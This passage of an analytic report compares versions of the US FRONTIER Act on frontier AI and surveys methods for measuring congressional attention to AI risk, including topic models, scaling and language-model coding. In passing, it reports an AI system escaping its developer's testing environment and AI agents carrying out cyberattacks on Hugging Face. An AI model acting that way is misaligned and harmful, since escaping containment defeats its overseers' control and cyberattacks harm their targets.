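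The table is based on the sponsors' guides to the two versions and was checked against the texts. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published a *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, and a second *Section-by-Section Summary* covers the July bill.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
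| How long the override lasts | Three years | No end date |
| Who must publish and follow a safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | The same developers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
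| Verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Tells the Attorney General within seven days | Tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Fine for breaking the transparency or verification rules | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Emergency orders | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model; fines of up to $10 million per violation per day |
| State attorneys general | Can opt in to receive reports and to sue | The same |
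| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, with double back pay | No protection |

The simplest reading of the last row is that the sponsors gave up on protecting whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the June draft's whistleblower section its best-thought-out provision. It also noted that the July bill lets any member of the public report an incident, so an employee could report one and then be fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further and said the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue.

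Committee jurisdiction probably explains at least part of why the whistleblower section is missing. A bill that goes to several committees can stall in any one of them, and the June section sent complaints to the Labor Department, which would have brought in another committee. The July bill also leaves out the workforce title and the section on the standards center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the Science Committee had already approved a separate Obernolte bill on the center in June, so he had moved that part of the draft rather than abandoned it. The sponsors also added the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" throughout the July text. Congress's power over such commerce is the usual constitutional basis for a law like this, but the phrase also matches the jurisdiction of the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Trahan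 sits.

So the sponsors seem to have cut the bill to fit one committee, though its criminal penalties could still bring in the Judiciary Committee. Members who only want attention have little reason to do this, which is modest evidence that the sponsors wanted a markup. It also makes the missing whistleblower section poor evidence of what either sponsor thinks about whistleblowers.

The change to preemption is harder to judge. *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the July bill as the result of seven weeks of feedback, reworked to narrow its override of state law. The override is narrower in subject matter, since the bill limits it to three areas. The sponsors' summary says the bill is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the July override is permanent, while the June one would have expired after three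 years.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives is also broader in one respect, because it blocks new state rules on reporting incidents, including loss of control over a deployed model. The June draft left alone any state law about what happens after a developer deploys a model. The July text also omits the June draft's explicit protection for common-law claims, although these may survive under an exception for generally applicable laws.

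The override would also apparently begin on enactment, since nothing delays it, while developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. The LessWrong post warned that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the override could survive without them. The post recommended severability language, but an ordinary severability clause would make that outcome more likely. The sponsors would instead need a clause that ends the override if the duties are struck down.

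The July bill's thresholds tightened requirements for some companies and loosened them for others. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI would have had too little revenue to meet the June draft's $500 million line. Under the July bill, it would need a safety framework and an annual audit. A company earning $2 billion a year and spending $3 billion would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft. Its 36-month spending of $9 billion falls just short of the July bill's line, so it would need only the ordinary audit. The July bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them.

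Emergency orders are the biggest addition. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then a renewable 90-day order. Willful violations could bring ten years in prison. But the same section makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the White House had recently issued an executive order on AI security. An AI company that feared improvised restrictions therefore had a reason to accept this section, which could satisfy both people who wanted a strong regulator and people who wanted a predictable one.

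Some critics of the June draft had also got what they wanted. *What They're Saying* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who called the revised bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. The praise is weak evidence because Trahan's office picked the quotations, but several of the supporters it chose said that flaws remained.

### What each sponsor protected

Outsiders can see that a clause changed but usually can't see who asked for the change. The sponsors' statements help a little. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes all six original sponsors, and the clauses each one singled out give a first guess at what that member cared about.

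Obernolte emphasized that oversight would fall on "the largest developers" and that companies would get clear rules. The high bar for licensed verification and the national standard both fit this. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for tying coverage to spending on AI research and development. The sponsors had made that change since June, and he or people he listens to had probably asked for it. Franklin also said the bill would focus only on a "handful of companies", which is not quite accurate. The July bill requires a transparency report from anyone who releases a model trained above 10^26 operations, whereas the June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

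Trahan mentioned transparency, independent oversight and "a single, clear national standard". The clauses suggest another concern that she didn't mention, state enforcement. Both versions kept the right of state attorneys general to receive reports and sue, even though the sponsors were restricting what state legislatures could do. Companies rarely want extra enforcers, so somebody probably defended that right, most likely Trahan.

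Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was more specific. She pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". The matching clause would require developers to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department, which would not necessarily inform the public.

None of the six mentioned the emergency orders. Perhaps the sponsors were wary of advertising a power to shut down American AI models, or perhaps they thought the audits were easier to explain. An analyst who worked from the press release would have missed the strongest power in the bill. It would also be a mistake to attribute the orders to the escape that Houchin described. The section on them runs to about sixteen pages, with detailed rules for hearings and appeals, and the text is stamped the same week as her remark, so the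 sponsors had almost certainly started on it earlier.

In July, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" and a first step. Members often say this about a compromise, so it is weak evidence on its own. But a month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he was pushing for new language on containing models and for a markup in September. Asking colleagues for committee time makes his earlier reservation more believable.

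### The November revision

On November 19, Trahan's office released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes press releases. The revision would let states keep laws stronger than the federal standard. It would also set up a full office for the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the program. This second change addresses a criticism from August, when the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the July bill created the office with one line in its definitions.

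The change on state laws looks like a reversal, since Trahan praised a single standard in July. One explanation is that the single standard was always Obernolte's priority, and that Trahan accepted it to get a bipartisan bill and dropped it when she wrote without him. The July changes, which had already narrowed the override, fit this account. But she didn't need anyone else's agreement for her own text, so she gave up very little by writing it. The text is good evidence of her position on state laws, though her priority will be clearer when she next has to choose between stronger state laws and a Republican cosponsor.

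Her acting alone is also ambiguous, because Obernolte may have refused to support the change or may still have been deciding. Members' offices often issue their own releases about joint bills, so the wording "her updated" Act is only mild evidence of a split.

The revision came sixteen days after the November 3 midterm election, but the timing alone does not show that the election result caused it. Pressure for changes had been building since the summer. Groups were asking for more protection for state laws in July, and Subramanyam wanted his new language in August. On September 16, Trahan and Obernolte signed a letter urging House leaders to act on AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in its release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), that the letter came in the wake of cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,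 and of warnings from people at leading AI companies.

The congressional calendar makes the timing even less informative. The House planned a six-week recess before the election, so a revision that began in September would naturally have appeared in November. An analyst might put the chance of a post-election release at 95 percent if the election caused the change, and 75 percent if the summer's events did. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so the timing should barely change anyone's estimate of the cause.

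An election can also change a text without changing anyone's priorities, because it alters which colleagues a sponsor will need next year and how much those colleagues can demand. H.R. 9925 will expire with this Congress in early January, so a version published in late November is probably an opening bid for the next Congress. Sponsors have good reason to ask for more in an opening bid than they expect to get.

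Dated documents could provide better evidence. A pre-election draft with the same protection for state laws would nearly rule out the election as the cause. If Trahan had refused that protection in September and offered it in November, with no new incident in between, the case that the election was the cause would be much stronger.

### Amendments that mislead

Comparing versions of a bill works best when the people changing it want it to pass, and some don't. A killer amendment is one that its supporters expect to defeat a bill that would otherwise have passed. The classic example is from 1956, when the House was considering federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, offered an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. The House adopted it by 225 to 192 and then defeated the bill by 224 to 194. Powell sincerely opposed segregation,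 but many Republicans voted for his amendment and then against the amended bill.

Political scientists still argue about whether the school bill would have passed without Powell's amendment. Wilkerson's *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (1999) found that successful killer amendments were extremely rare, and could not attribute the defeat of any bill it examined to an alleged one. An analyst should therefore assume that an amendment is sincere unless there are specific reasons to doubt it.

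The best test of whether an amendment's supporters are sincere is how they vote on the final bill. Suppose a committee considers the FRONTIER Act and a member moves to delete the override of state laws. A Democrat might do this because they like the state laws. A Republican who wants no federal regulation might support the same amendment to sink the bill, because the national standard is the main thing the bill offers Republicans and industry. If the amendment passes and that Republican then votes against the bill, the first vote is poor evidence of any concern for states. Someone who votes for both is probably sincere. Before the final vote, an analyst can often check whether the member has supported anything like the amendment when no bill was at stake.

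Members also offer some amendments mainly to make others vote on them. A typical sign is that the bill's manager offers to accept the amendment by voice vote and its sponsor insists on a recorded vote anyway. Another is that the amendment is to the annual budget resolution, which never becomes law, so adopting the amendment changes no law. By contrast, when senators voted in 2025 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws, they were amending a bill that was about to become law. In committee, a member may offer an amendment and then withdraw it after the chair promises to work on the issue. This leaves no vote to count, but the member may well have gained more than a member who insisted on a roll call and lost.

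The differences between an introduced bill and the committee's version often reflect the chair's priorities more than the sponsor's. The chair's text may combine pieces of a dozen other bills, and the sponsor may have agreed to all of it or first seen it the night before. An analyst can look for what the sponsor gave up by comparing the chair's text with the sponsor's bill, then checking whether the sponsor tried to restore anything by amendment.

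Sometimes two versions of a bill share only a number. The Affordable Care Act became law as H.R. 3590, which the House had passed as a tax bill to help members of the military buy homes. The Senate needed a House tax bill to work with, so it replaced the text with its health plan. Someone who compared the two versions without knowing this could wrongly conclude that Congress gave up a tax break for soldiers in exchange for health insurance.

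## Measuring attention to AI risk in press releases and speeches

Drafts and amendments are evidence about the few members who write or change AI bills. Nearly every member issues press releases, and many give speeches, so an analyst can use these to compare members who have never worked on an AI bill. The usual measure is the share of everything a senator's office put out in a year that was about AI risk. A high share is good evidence that the senator wants people to hear about the subject. It doesn't by itself show that the senator will work on it, but political scientists have some evidence on that question too.

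### Counting keywords

The simplest method is to search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and divide the number of releases that contain either term by the number the office issued. Capitol Releases' *Trending*, a page that tracks Senate and House releases since January 2025, counts each release once no matter how often a word appears in it, so one long release can't dominate. But it ranks senators by totals rather than shares. Dick Durbin of Illinois and Patty Murray of Washington appear on most of its lists of senators who use currently popular words, probably because their offices publish a lot. A ranking by totals would favor them on AI too.

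Dividing by output doesn't correct for a search that finds the wrong releases. A senator announcing a university grant may mention AI once, in a list with quantum computing and biotechnology. "AI safety" may mean protecting children from chatbots. Even an event wholly about AI can have little to do with catastrophic risk. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's energy use and climate effects, according to an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. Searches also miss releases that mention only "superintelligence" or "frontier models".

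Search errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but they change with the news. If a search finds 40 releases one year and 80 the next, but only 10 and then 12 of them concern catastrophic risk, the count has doubled while attention to the risk has risen by a fifth. An analyst should therefore read a random sample of the hits from each period, plus a sample of the releases the search skipped.

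### Grimmer's expressed agenda model

A topic model sorts texts by all their words instead of by a few chosen ones. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Topic Model for Political Texts* (Grimmer, 2009) presents one designed to compare senators. Grimmer uses the term "expressed agenda" for the attention a senator gives each subject in public statements, and warns that it may differ from what the senator and staff spend their time on in Washington.

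Grimmer collected all 24,236 press releases that Senate offices issued in 2007. The average office issued four and a half a week, partly because local newspapers reuse the text. The St. Paul *Pioneer Press*, for example, used material from 13 percent of Amy Klobuchar's releases that year.

The program first discards the releases' word order, capital letters and punctuation, and reduces words to their stems, so that "family" and "families" both become "famili". It also drops very common words, stems that occur in fewer than 0.5 percent of releases, and words that appear in more than 90 percent of any one senator's releases, such as the senator's name. This left 1,988 stems.

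The model then assumes a simplified story about how releases come into being:

1. Each senator i has a list of attention shares, πᵢ = (πᵢ₁, πᵢ₂, …, πᵢ₄₃), one for each of 43 topics. The shares are positive and add up to 1. Every senator's list comes from the same Senate-wide distribution: πᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α).
2. For each release j, the senator picks exactly one topic at random, with probabilities equal to the shares: τᵢⱼ ~ Multinomial(1, πᵢ). A senator with a share of 0.06 for a topic picks it about six times in a hundred.
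3. The chosen topic k determines the mix of words: xᵢⱼ ~ von Mises–Fisher(μₖ, κ).

The third step works as follows. A cleaned release is a list y of 1,988 counts, one for each stem. The model rescales the list to length 1, x = y / √(y · y), so that a long release and a short one with the same proportions of words look identical. Each release is then an arrow of length 1. Each topic has a central arrow, μₖ, which is in effect the typical release on that topic. A release is more probable under a topic if its arrow points in nearly the same direction as the topic's:

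f(x) = c(κ) · exp(κ μₖ · x)

The dot product μₖ · x equals 1 when the two arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The number κ sets how tightly releases cluster around their center, and c(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Grimmer fixed κ at 100 for every topic and found that values from 50 to 500 gave the same substantive results.

Given the shares πᵢₖ and centers μₖ, the probability that a release x belongs to topic k is proportional to πᵢₖ · exp(κ μₖ · x). Suppose a senator devotes 10 percent of her releases to energy and 1 percent to AI, and issues one about data centers. The release's dot product is 0.50 with the energy center and 0.53 with the AI center. Her shares favor energy by 10 to 1, but if κ is 100, the wording favors AI by exp(100 × 0.03), or about 20 to 1, so the release is about twice as likely to belong to AI as to energy.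 The model uses the senator's shares, but a small difference in wording can outweigh them.

Nobody knows the shares or the centers in advance, so the computer starts from a guess, assigns the releases to topics, recalculates the centers and shares from those assignments, and repeats until the results settle. Grimmer ran the procedure from 100 random starting points and kept the best run.

The result for each senator is a range of plausible shares, and the range is wider for senators who issue few releases. The model also pulls those senators toward the rest of the chamber. If the topic of every release were certain, the estimated share would be:

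(releases on the topic + αₖ) / (all releases + sum of the α's)

Suppose α is 0.5 for each of the 43 topics, or 21.5 in total. A senator with 14 AI releases out of 234 gets 14.5 / 255.5, or 5.7 percent, compared with 6.0 percent from simple division. A senator with no AI releases out of 20 gets 0.5 / 41.5, or 1.2 percent, rather than zero, because 20 releases are too few to show that the senator ignores the subject.

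All senators share the same 43 topics, which is essential for comparing them. Grimmer showed why by running a topic model separately on the releases of New Jersey's two senators, Frank Lautenberg and Robert Menendez. Both had issued the same joint statement on toxic waste, but the models put Lautenberg's copy under regulation and Menendez's under economic growth. Separate models would cause the same problem for joint releases on AI bills.

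An analyst has to choose the number of topics and name them. Grimmer tried between 5 and 85. With too few, the model merged separate issues, and with too many it split single ones. A second method that estimates the number itself found 40 to 45. To name each topic, Grimmer read ten of its releases and listed the stems with the highest mutual information, which measures how much a stem w reveals about whether a release belongs to topic k:

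I(k|w) = H(k) − H(k|w)

H(k) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a randomly chosen release belongs to the topic. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer, yes or no. H(k|w) is the uncertainty left after checking whether the release contains the stem. For the Iraq war topic, the top stems included "iraq", "troop" and "withdraw".

Thirteen of the 43 topics in Grimmer's analysis of 2007 Senate press releases concerned federal money, mostly for the senator's home state. None concerned AI, as expected at the time, but a similar analysis today could still miss AI risk. The cleaning step drops any word stem that occurs in fewer than 0.5 percent of releases, or about 121 releases in a collection of that size. "Superintelligence" might fall below that threshold, and releases on catastrophic risk would then probably be grouped with those on data centers and deepfakes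 in a general technology topic.

Assigning one topic to each release also works poorly for some AI statements. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army escaping human control. Moments later he warned that China was pushing to dominate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (U.S. Congress 2025). The model would have to classify his remarks as either loss of control or competition with China. Analysts who already know which topic they want to measure are better off labeling statements for it directly, which language models have made cheap.

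### How Grimmer tested the model

Grimmer first checked whether the topics followed events. Releases the model labeled as immigration peaked on the days of two failed votes to end debate on the 2007 immigration bill. Releases about the Attorney General rose when Alberto Gonzales faced a no-confidence vote and again when he resigned.

The next two tests compared the senators' shares with their committee roles and their states. Committee leaders should talk more about their committees' subjects, and they did in 40 of 47 comparisons. Daniel Akaka, who chaired the Veterans' Affairs Committee, gave veterans 36 percent of his releases, 20 percentage points more than any other senator. Wyoming's senators averaged 18 percent on public land, Gulf Coast senators talked more about disasters, and senators from states with many farms talked more about agriculture.

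Committee roles make legislators' interest in AI harder to measure. As Commerce chairman, Ted Cruz would probably issue press releases on AI even if the subject didn't interest him. Comparing him with earlier chairs or other members of the committee would give a better measure of his interest.

The last test used a March 2008 vote in which the Senate rejected, by 29 to 71, a one-year ban on earmarks (funds that members direct to particular projects). Senators who had devoted a larger share of their 2007 press releases to money for their states were more likely to vote against the ban. The relationship held after Grimmer adjusted for each senator's ideal point, an estimated position on a scale inferred from other votes, so the releases provided information beyond the voting record.

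### Speeches instead of releases

*How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs* (Quinn, Monroe and colleagues, 2010) introduces another model and applies it to more than 118,000 Senate speeches from 1997 to 2004, about 70 million words. This model also discovers topics from the words, and estimates how narrow topics nest inside broader ones. As Grimmer explains, it uses the date of each speech but not the speaker. It therefore measures how the attention of the whole Senate changes over time, while the expressed agenda model measures how senators differ from one another.

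Forecasters need data on both individual senators and the whole chamber, because a rise in one senator's AI statements means little without knowing what the rest of the chamber was doing. Floor speeches are a limited source on individual senators because they tend to speak about whatever is on the floor, and bills on frontier models seldom get there. Senators can issue press releases about AI without waiting for floor time.

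### From topics to positions

Neither model shows which side a member is on. For example, members of both parties are fond of the phrase "AI race," according to a news story that ArcaMax carried, but they use it to justify very different policies. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said at a hearing that he worried the phrase had become commonplace, and he asked what strategies lay behind it.

Some methods try to place speakers on a scale from their words alone. The best known is Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008 and first applied to German party manifestos. It assumes that the number of times speaker i uses word j follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with this average:

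exp(aᵢ + bⱼ + cⱼθᵢ)

Here aᵢ reflects how much the speaker says overall, bⱼ how common the word is, θᵢ the speaker's position, and cⱼ how strongly the word separates the two ends of the scale. If cⱼ is 0.7, a speaker at position 1 uses the word about twice as often as a speaker at position 0 with the same aᵢ, since exp(0.7) ≈ 2. The program estimates all these numbers together from the word counts, without using the words' meanings.

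Wordfish works best when all the texts cover the same topics, as party manifestos roughly do. If one senator spends the year on AI and biological weapons and another on the electricity that data centers use, Wordfish would place them far apart because their vocabularies differ, even if both want mandatory testing of frontier models. Two senators who talk constantly about the race with China would land close together even if one wanted to license AI companies and the other to deregulate them.

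Some words that separate the parties have nothing to do with policy. When Capitol Releases ranked the words in release titles most skewed toward one party, the lists consisted largely of members' names. "Pressley," for example, appeared in 409 Democratic titles and no Republican ones. An analyst has to remove names, home states and office boilerplate before scaling the texts.

In 2016 Benjamin Lauderdale and Alexander Herzog published a method that runs Wordfish separately on each debate to estimate speakers' positions. Everyone in a debate is discussing roughly the same subject, so differences in wording are more likely to reflect disagreement. The method then combines these positions into one overall scale, giving more weight to debates whose divisions match the general pattern. In the Irish parliament, the main scale separated the government from the opposition. In the US Senate, scores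 within each party correlated moderately with scores from roll-call votes.

The method needs many debates, and Congress has had very few on AI risk. Analysts could treat hearings as debates, but each member speaks for only a few minutes. The combined scale would also mostly reflect the hundreds of debates on other subjects, so it would show roughly how liberal or conservative a senator sounds. That is a poor guide to senators' views on AI risk, on which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have sponsored a bill together.

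### Whether statements predict action

Grimmer's dissertation, *Representational Style* (2010), uses more than 64,000 Senate press releases from 2005 to 2007 and concludes that the way senators present themselves to constituents is much more than empty talk. Senators kept stable styles over the three years. Those who talked a lot about federal money also tended to vote for it, even after Grimmer adjusted for party and ideal point.

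The dissertation also describes senators claiming credit they had not earned. They had no influence over which fire departments won federal grants, but they announced the grants anyway, often before the agency did. Senators who talked more about fire grants in these releases were less likely to vote for the earmark ban. Even a misleading release can therefore help predict a senator's vote.

Senators whose voters depend on federal spending have a lasting reason both to advertise it and to protect it, so talking about it probably doesn't cause the senators' votes. Statements about AI would predict votes in the same way only if they also have a lasting cause, such as a senator's convictions or a large AI industry in the state. A press release prompted by one week of alarming news is little help in predicting a vote a year later.

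The political scientist Tracy Sulkin tested whether candidates who advertise on an issue later work on it. Her study, described in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *News flash*, covered 391 winning House candidates and 84 winning Senate candidates from 1998, 2000 and 2002. Sulkin and her assistants coded the candidates' television ads for 18 issues, then coded the bills the winners introduced or cosponsored in the following term. On 14 of the 18 issues, winners who had talked about the issue differed significantly in activity from those who had not, even in the strictest statistical model.

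Some kinds of campaign ad were better signals of later legislative activity than others. In an interview with the University of Illinois News Bureau, *Do a candidate's promises match their deeds when elected?*, Sulkin said that candidates who made vague appeals on an issue were as active on it afterward as those with detailed plans. Candidates offered details mainly because they were in close races. Those who only attacked their opponents on an issue were no more active on it than those who never raised it. Safer members generally followed through more than vulnerable ones, except for a small group with almost no opposition. Sulkin (2012), in *Mechanisms Underlying Promise Keeping*, adds that links between campaign appeals and later activity were more common in the House than in the Senate.

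So an analyst should not discount a member's AI statement just because it lacks a plan, but should give little weight to one that merely attacks an opponent for being too close to AI companies. Sulkin's evidence is limited because her measure of follow-through includes acts that take little effort, such as cosponsorship, and a statistically significant difference can be small. She also studied paid advertising, where candidates can afford to cover only a few subjects, while an office can put out a press release on anything.

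The main weakness of press releases as evidence of priorities is that legislators may issue few about the issues they work on most. Offices write releases for constituents and local papers, and issue them when they have little to lose by doing so. A senator in delicate negotiations over an AI bill may say nothing for weeks, and one who is quietly blocking the bill has even less reason to publicize what they are doing. A count of releases would rank both below a colleague who has no role in the talks but publishes a statement every few days.

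AI tools are further reducing the effort needed to produce statements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that congressional staff use chatbots to speed up their work, though at least one avoids using them for anything in her boss's name. One Republican aide said that a subcommittee had used AI to help generate questions for lawmakers to ask at a hearing. A sharp question about loss of control may therefore have taken a staff member only a minute to produce. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, found that AI-written speeches are wordier and less specific, with fewer references to particular bills. This inflates raw word counts and makes speeches harder to sort by topic.

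### Counts of what members have said about AI

Three projects in 2026 tried to classify what every member of Congress had said about AI. Their results are not comparable because they used different questions.

In January, Zephaniah Roe's post *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used one language model to search for statements by each member of Congress and another to score them on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI). In June, *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (2026), from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, sorted members by their attitude to AI in general. In November, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) graded members on how seriously they took catastrophic risk in their statements.

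| Count | Coding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roe, January | A language model scored each member's public statements for belief in AGI, concern about existential risk, and focus on China | About 20 members took AGI seriously; the search found no substantial AI quotes from 151 |
| NOTUS, June | A journalist labeled members critical, positive or mixed, from their statements and the bills they sponsored, then asked their offices whether they agreed | 256 members labeled; nearly 70 percent of Republicans positive, nearly 60 percent of Democrats critical |
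| Amram, November | A language model gave letter grades, with A or B for statements that take catastrophic risk seriously; Amram then checked nearly all the senators and fewer House members | 42 senators and 120 House members of the next Congress graded A or B |

Attention clearly rose between the first and last rows, but much of the increase from 20 members to 162 in ten months could come from the different rules. Taking AGI seriously also doesn't necessarily mean worrying about it. About a third of the members on Roe's list were mainly concerned about losing a race to China, including Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose cooperation the FRONTIER Act would probably need.

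The rules also affect how partisan the subject looks. NOTUS found a wide gap between the parties, while Roe found no obvious partisan split on AGI, though the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats. Both findings can be right, because a Republican can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still fear losing control of it.

The final NOTUS labels partly reflect how members wanted to look in June, because NOTUS changed some of them after hearing from members' offices. The first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, until their staff called and wrote to object. Dave Min of California had said that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands", but NOTUS moved him to the mixed group after his office sent a milder statement. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was *very* positive.

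Amram's grades come closest to measuring concern about catastrophic risk. But they measure whether a member has said something serious, which is evidence of a position, and don't account for how much the member says about other topics. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, earned an A partly for writing that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today". To judge whether this was a priority for him, an analyst would also need to know how many statements he made in total.

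### A senator and the chamber

Suppose an analyst has labeled every Senate press release correctly. Between two periods of equal length, the share of one senator's releases about AI rises from 2 percent to 6 percent, and the Senate average rises from 1 percent to 5 percent.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Senator's AI share | 2% | 6% |
| Chamber's AI share | 1% | 5% |
| Senator minus chamber | 1 point | 1 point |
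| Senator divided by chamber | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The senator's office could truthfully announce that it had tripled its attention to AI, but the chamber's average rose fivefold. The difference between the senator's share and the average did not change, while the ratio between them fell from 2 to 1.2. The difference is easier to interpret when shares are this small, because one extra release can double a ratio. Neither measure suggests that AI became more of a priority for this senator than for the others.

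The shares are also imprecise. If the senator issued 200 releases in each period, the number about AI risk rose from 4 to 12. The standard error of the second share is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or 1.7 points, so the senator's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent, a range that easily includes the chamber's 5 percent.

When a whole chamber starts talking more about AI risk at once, the cause is usually outside the chamber. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender 2026) described such a moment after the Anthropic insiders' warnings in September. In a month like that, even an indifferent senator has to say something. If AI risk rises to 6 percent of a senator's statements that month, an analyst might guess that the chance of this was 80 percent if the senator had made AI risk a priority and 60 percent if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, so the rise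 is very weak evidence that the senator prioritizes AI risk. If the chamber had stayed at 1 percent, the chance for a senator who had not made it a priority might be only 10 percent, for a ratio of 8.

The most useful figure may be the senator's lead over the chamber months later. If the chamber falls back to 2 percent and the senator stays at 6, that lead has grown from 1 point to 4. Grimmer found that senators' styles are usually stable, so a lasting change deserves more weight than a spike.

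Checking which subjects lost share also helps, because shares add up to 100 percent and the senator's 4 extra points must have come from other subjects. The increase is better evidence of a priority if it replaced announcements of money for the home state, which voters reward, than if it replaced a subject that had dropped out of the news.

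## Using language models to code what legislators say

When a senator's AI releases rise from 4 to 12, as in that example, eight wrong labels could create or hide the whole increase. Few analysts can read everything, so many now use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They send it a text with written instructions, and it returns labels. The analyst chooses the categories in advance, whereas a topic model derives them from the words in the texts, and can ask for something as specific as loss of control.

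The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a codebook that defines every label.
2. Have two people label a random sample by hand and settle their differences. This is the validation set.
3. Run the model on every text with the same codebook.
4. Compare the model's labels with the validation set and measure its errors.
5. Correct the totals for those errors.
6. Repeat the run with other prompts and models, and report all the results.

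Researchers often skip hand labeling and error checks. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label texts for social science. Of the 85 that recommended the models, 48 ignored validation.

### A codebook for AI risk

A codebook should define each label precisely enough that two coders working independently would apply it the same way. The one below has four fields, which a coder fills in for every statement or clause.

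| Field | Label | Use it when | Do not use it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (all that apply) | Loss of control | An AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, or they cannot stop it | "Out of control" describes spending or an industry |
| | Weapons | AI helps someone make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons | The speaker only praises military uses of AI |
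| | Child safety | AI products harm minors | Children appear only as future workers |
| | Jobs | AI reduces employment, pay or workers' control over their work | The speaker only promises new jobs |
| | Competition with China | The danger is that China will lead in AI | The text mentions China in passing |
| | Other, or none | No label above fits | |
| Request (all that apply) | None; study; disclosure; testing or audit; power to block a model; support for AI companies; fewer rules | The speaker asks for it | The speaker only describes someone else's proposal |
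| Who is bound | Nobody; an agency; companies; states | Refusing would be illegal if the request became law | The verb is "encourage" or "consider", or "must" is only rhetoric |
| Depth | Passing or substantial | Substantial means at least two sentences about the harm | AI is one item in a list |

The statement "AI companies must test their models for bioweapons risk before release" gets the labels weapons, testing and companies. "AI companies must take bioweapons seriously" mentions the same harm but would not bind anyone. For clauses in a bill, the coder can use the earlier ten-item checklist to decide who is bound. A statement can get more than one harm label, so Raja Krishnamoorthi's remarks about *The Matrix* and China get both loss of control and competition with China. A topic model would have a problem with these remarks.

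The harm a legislator sees and the action they want need separate fields, because people who see the same danger often want different things. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to find and code what members of 33 national parliaments said about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 2023 to 2026. They recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity, and separately what the speaker wanted done. Social democrats mentioned threats about as often as opportunities but still leaned toward expanding the use of AI, while the radical left mostly wanted regulation and restriction.

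The depth field is there because a mention can mean very little. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded 18 reports by state AI committees by hand and scored how deeply each one dealt with a benefit or risk. The reports gave more weight to benefits and tended to discuss risks superficially.

Hearings need an extra rule, since a member who asks whether a model could copy itself out of a lab may only want information. The codebook in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) separates opinionated or grandstanding speech from factual or information-seeking speech. A question asked only to embarrass a witness counts as grandstanding, while a request for a fact or an expert opinion counts as information-seeking. An analyst coding AI risk could give information-seeking questions no harm label.

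The model should get one text at a time, as Loffredo and Yun (2025) recommend in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, because complicated requests can overload the system. The model also needs the context of each clause. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a North Carolina chatbot bill, where the meaning of a user-consent rule depends on the list of requirements it belongs to. So the prompt should contain the clause, the heading of its list, the bill's definitions and the full codebook. Asking the model to quote the words that justify each label also helps, because a simple program can then check that those words are in the text.

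### Labeling the validation set

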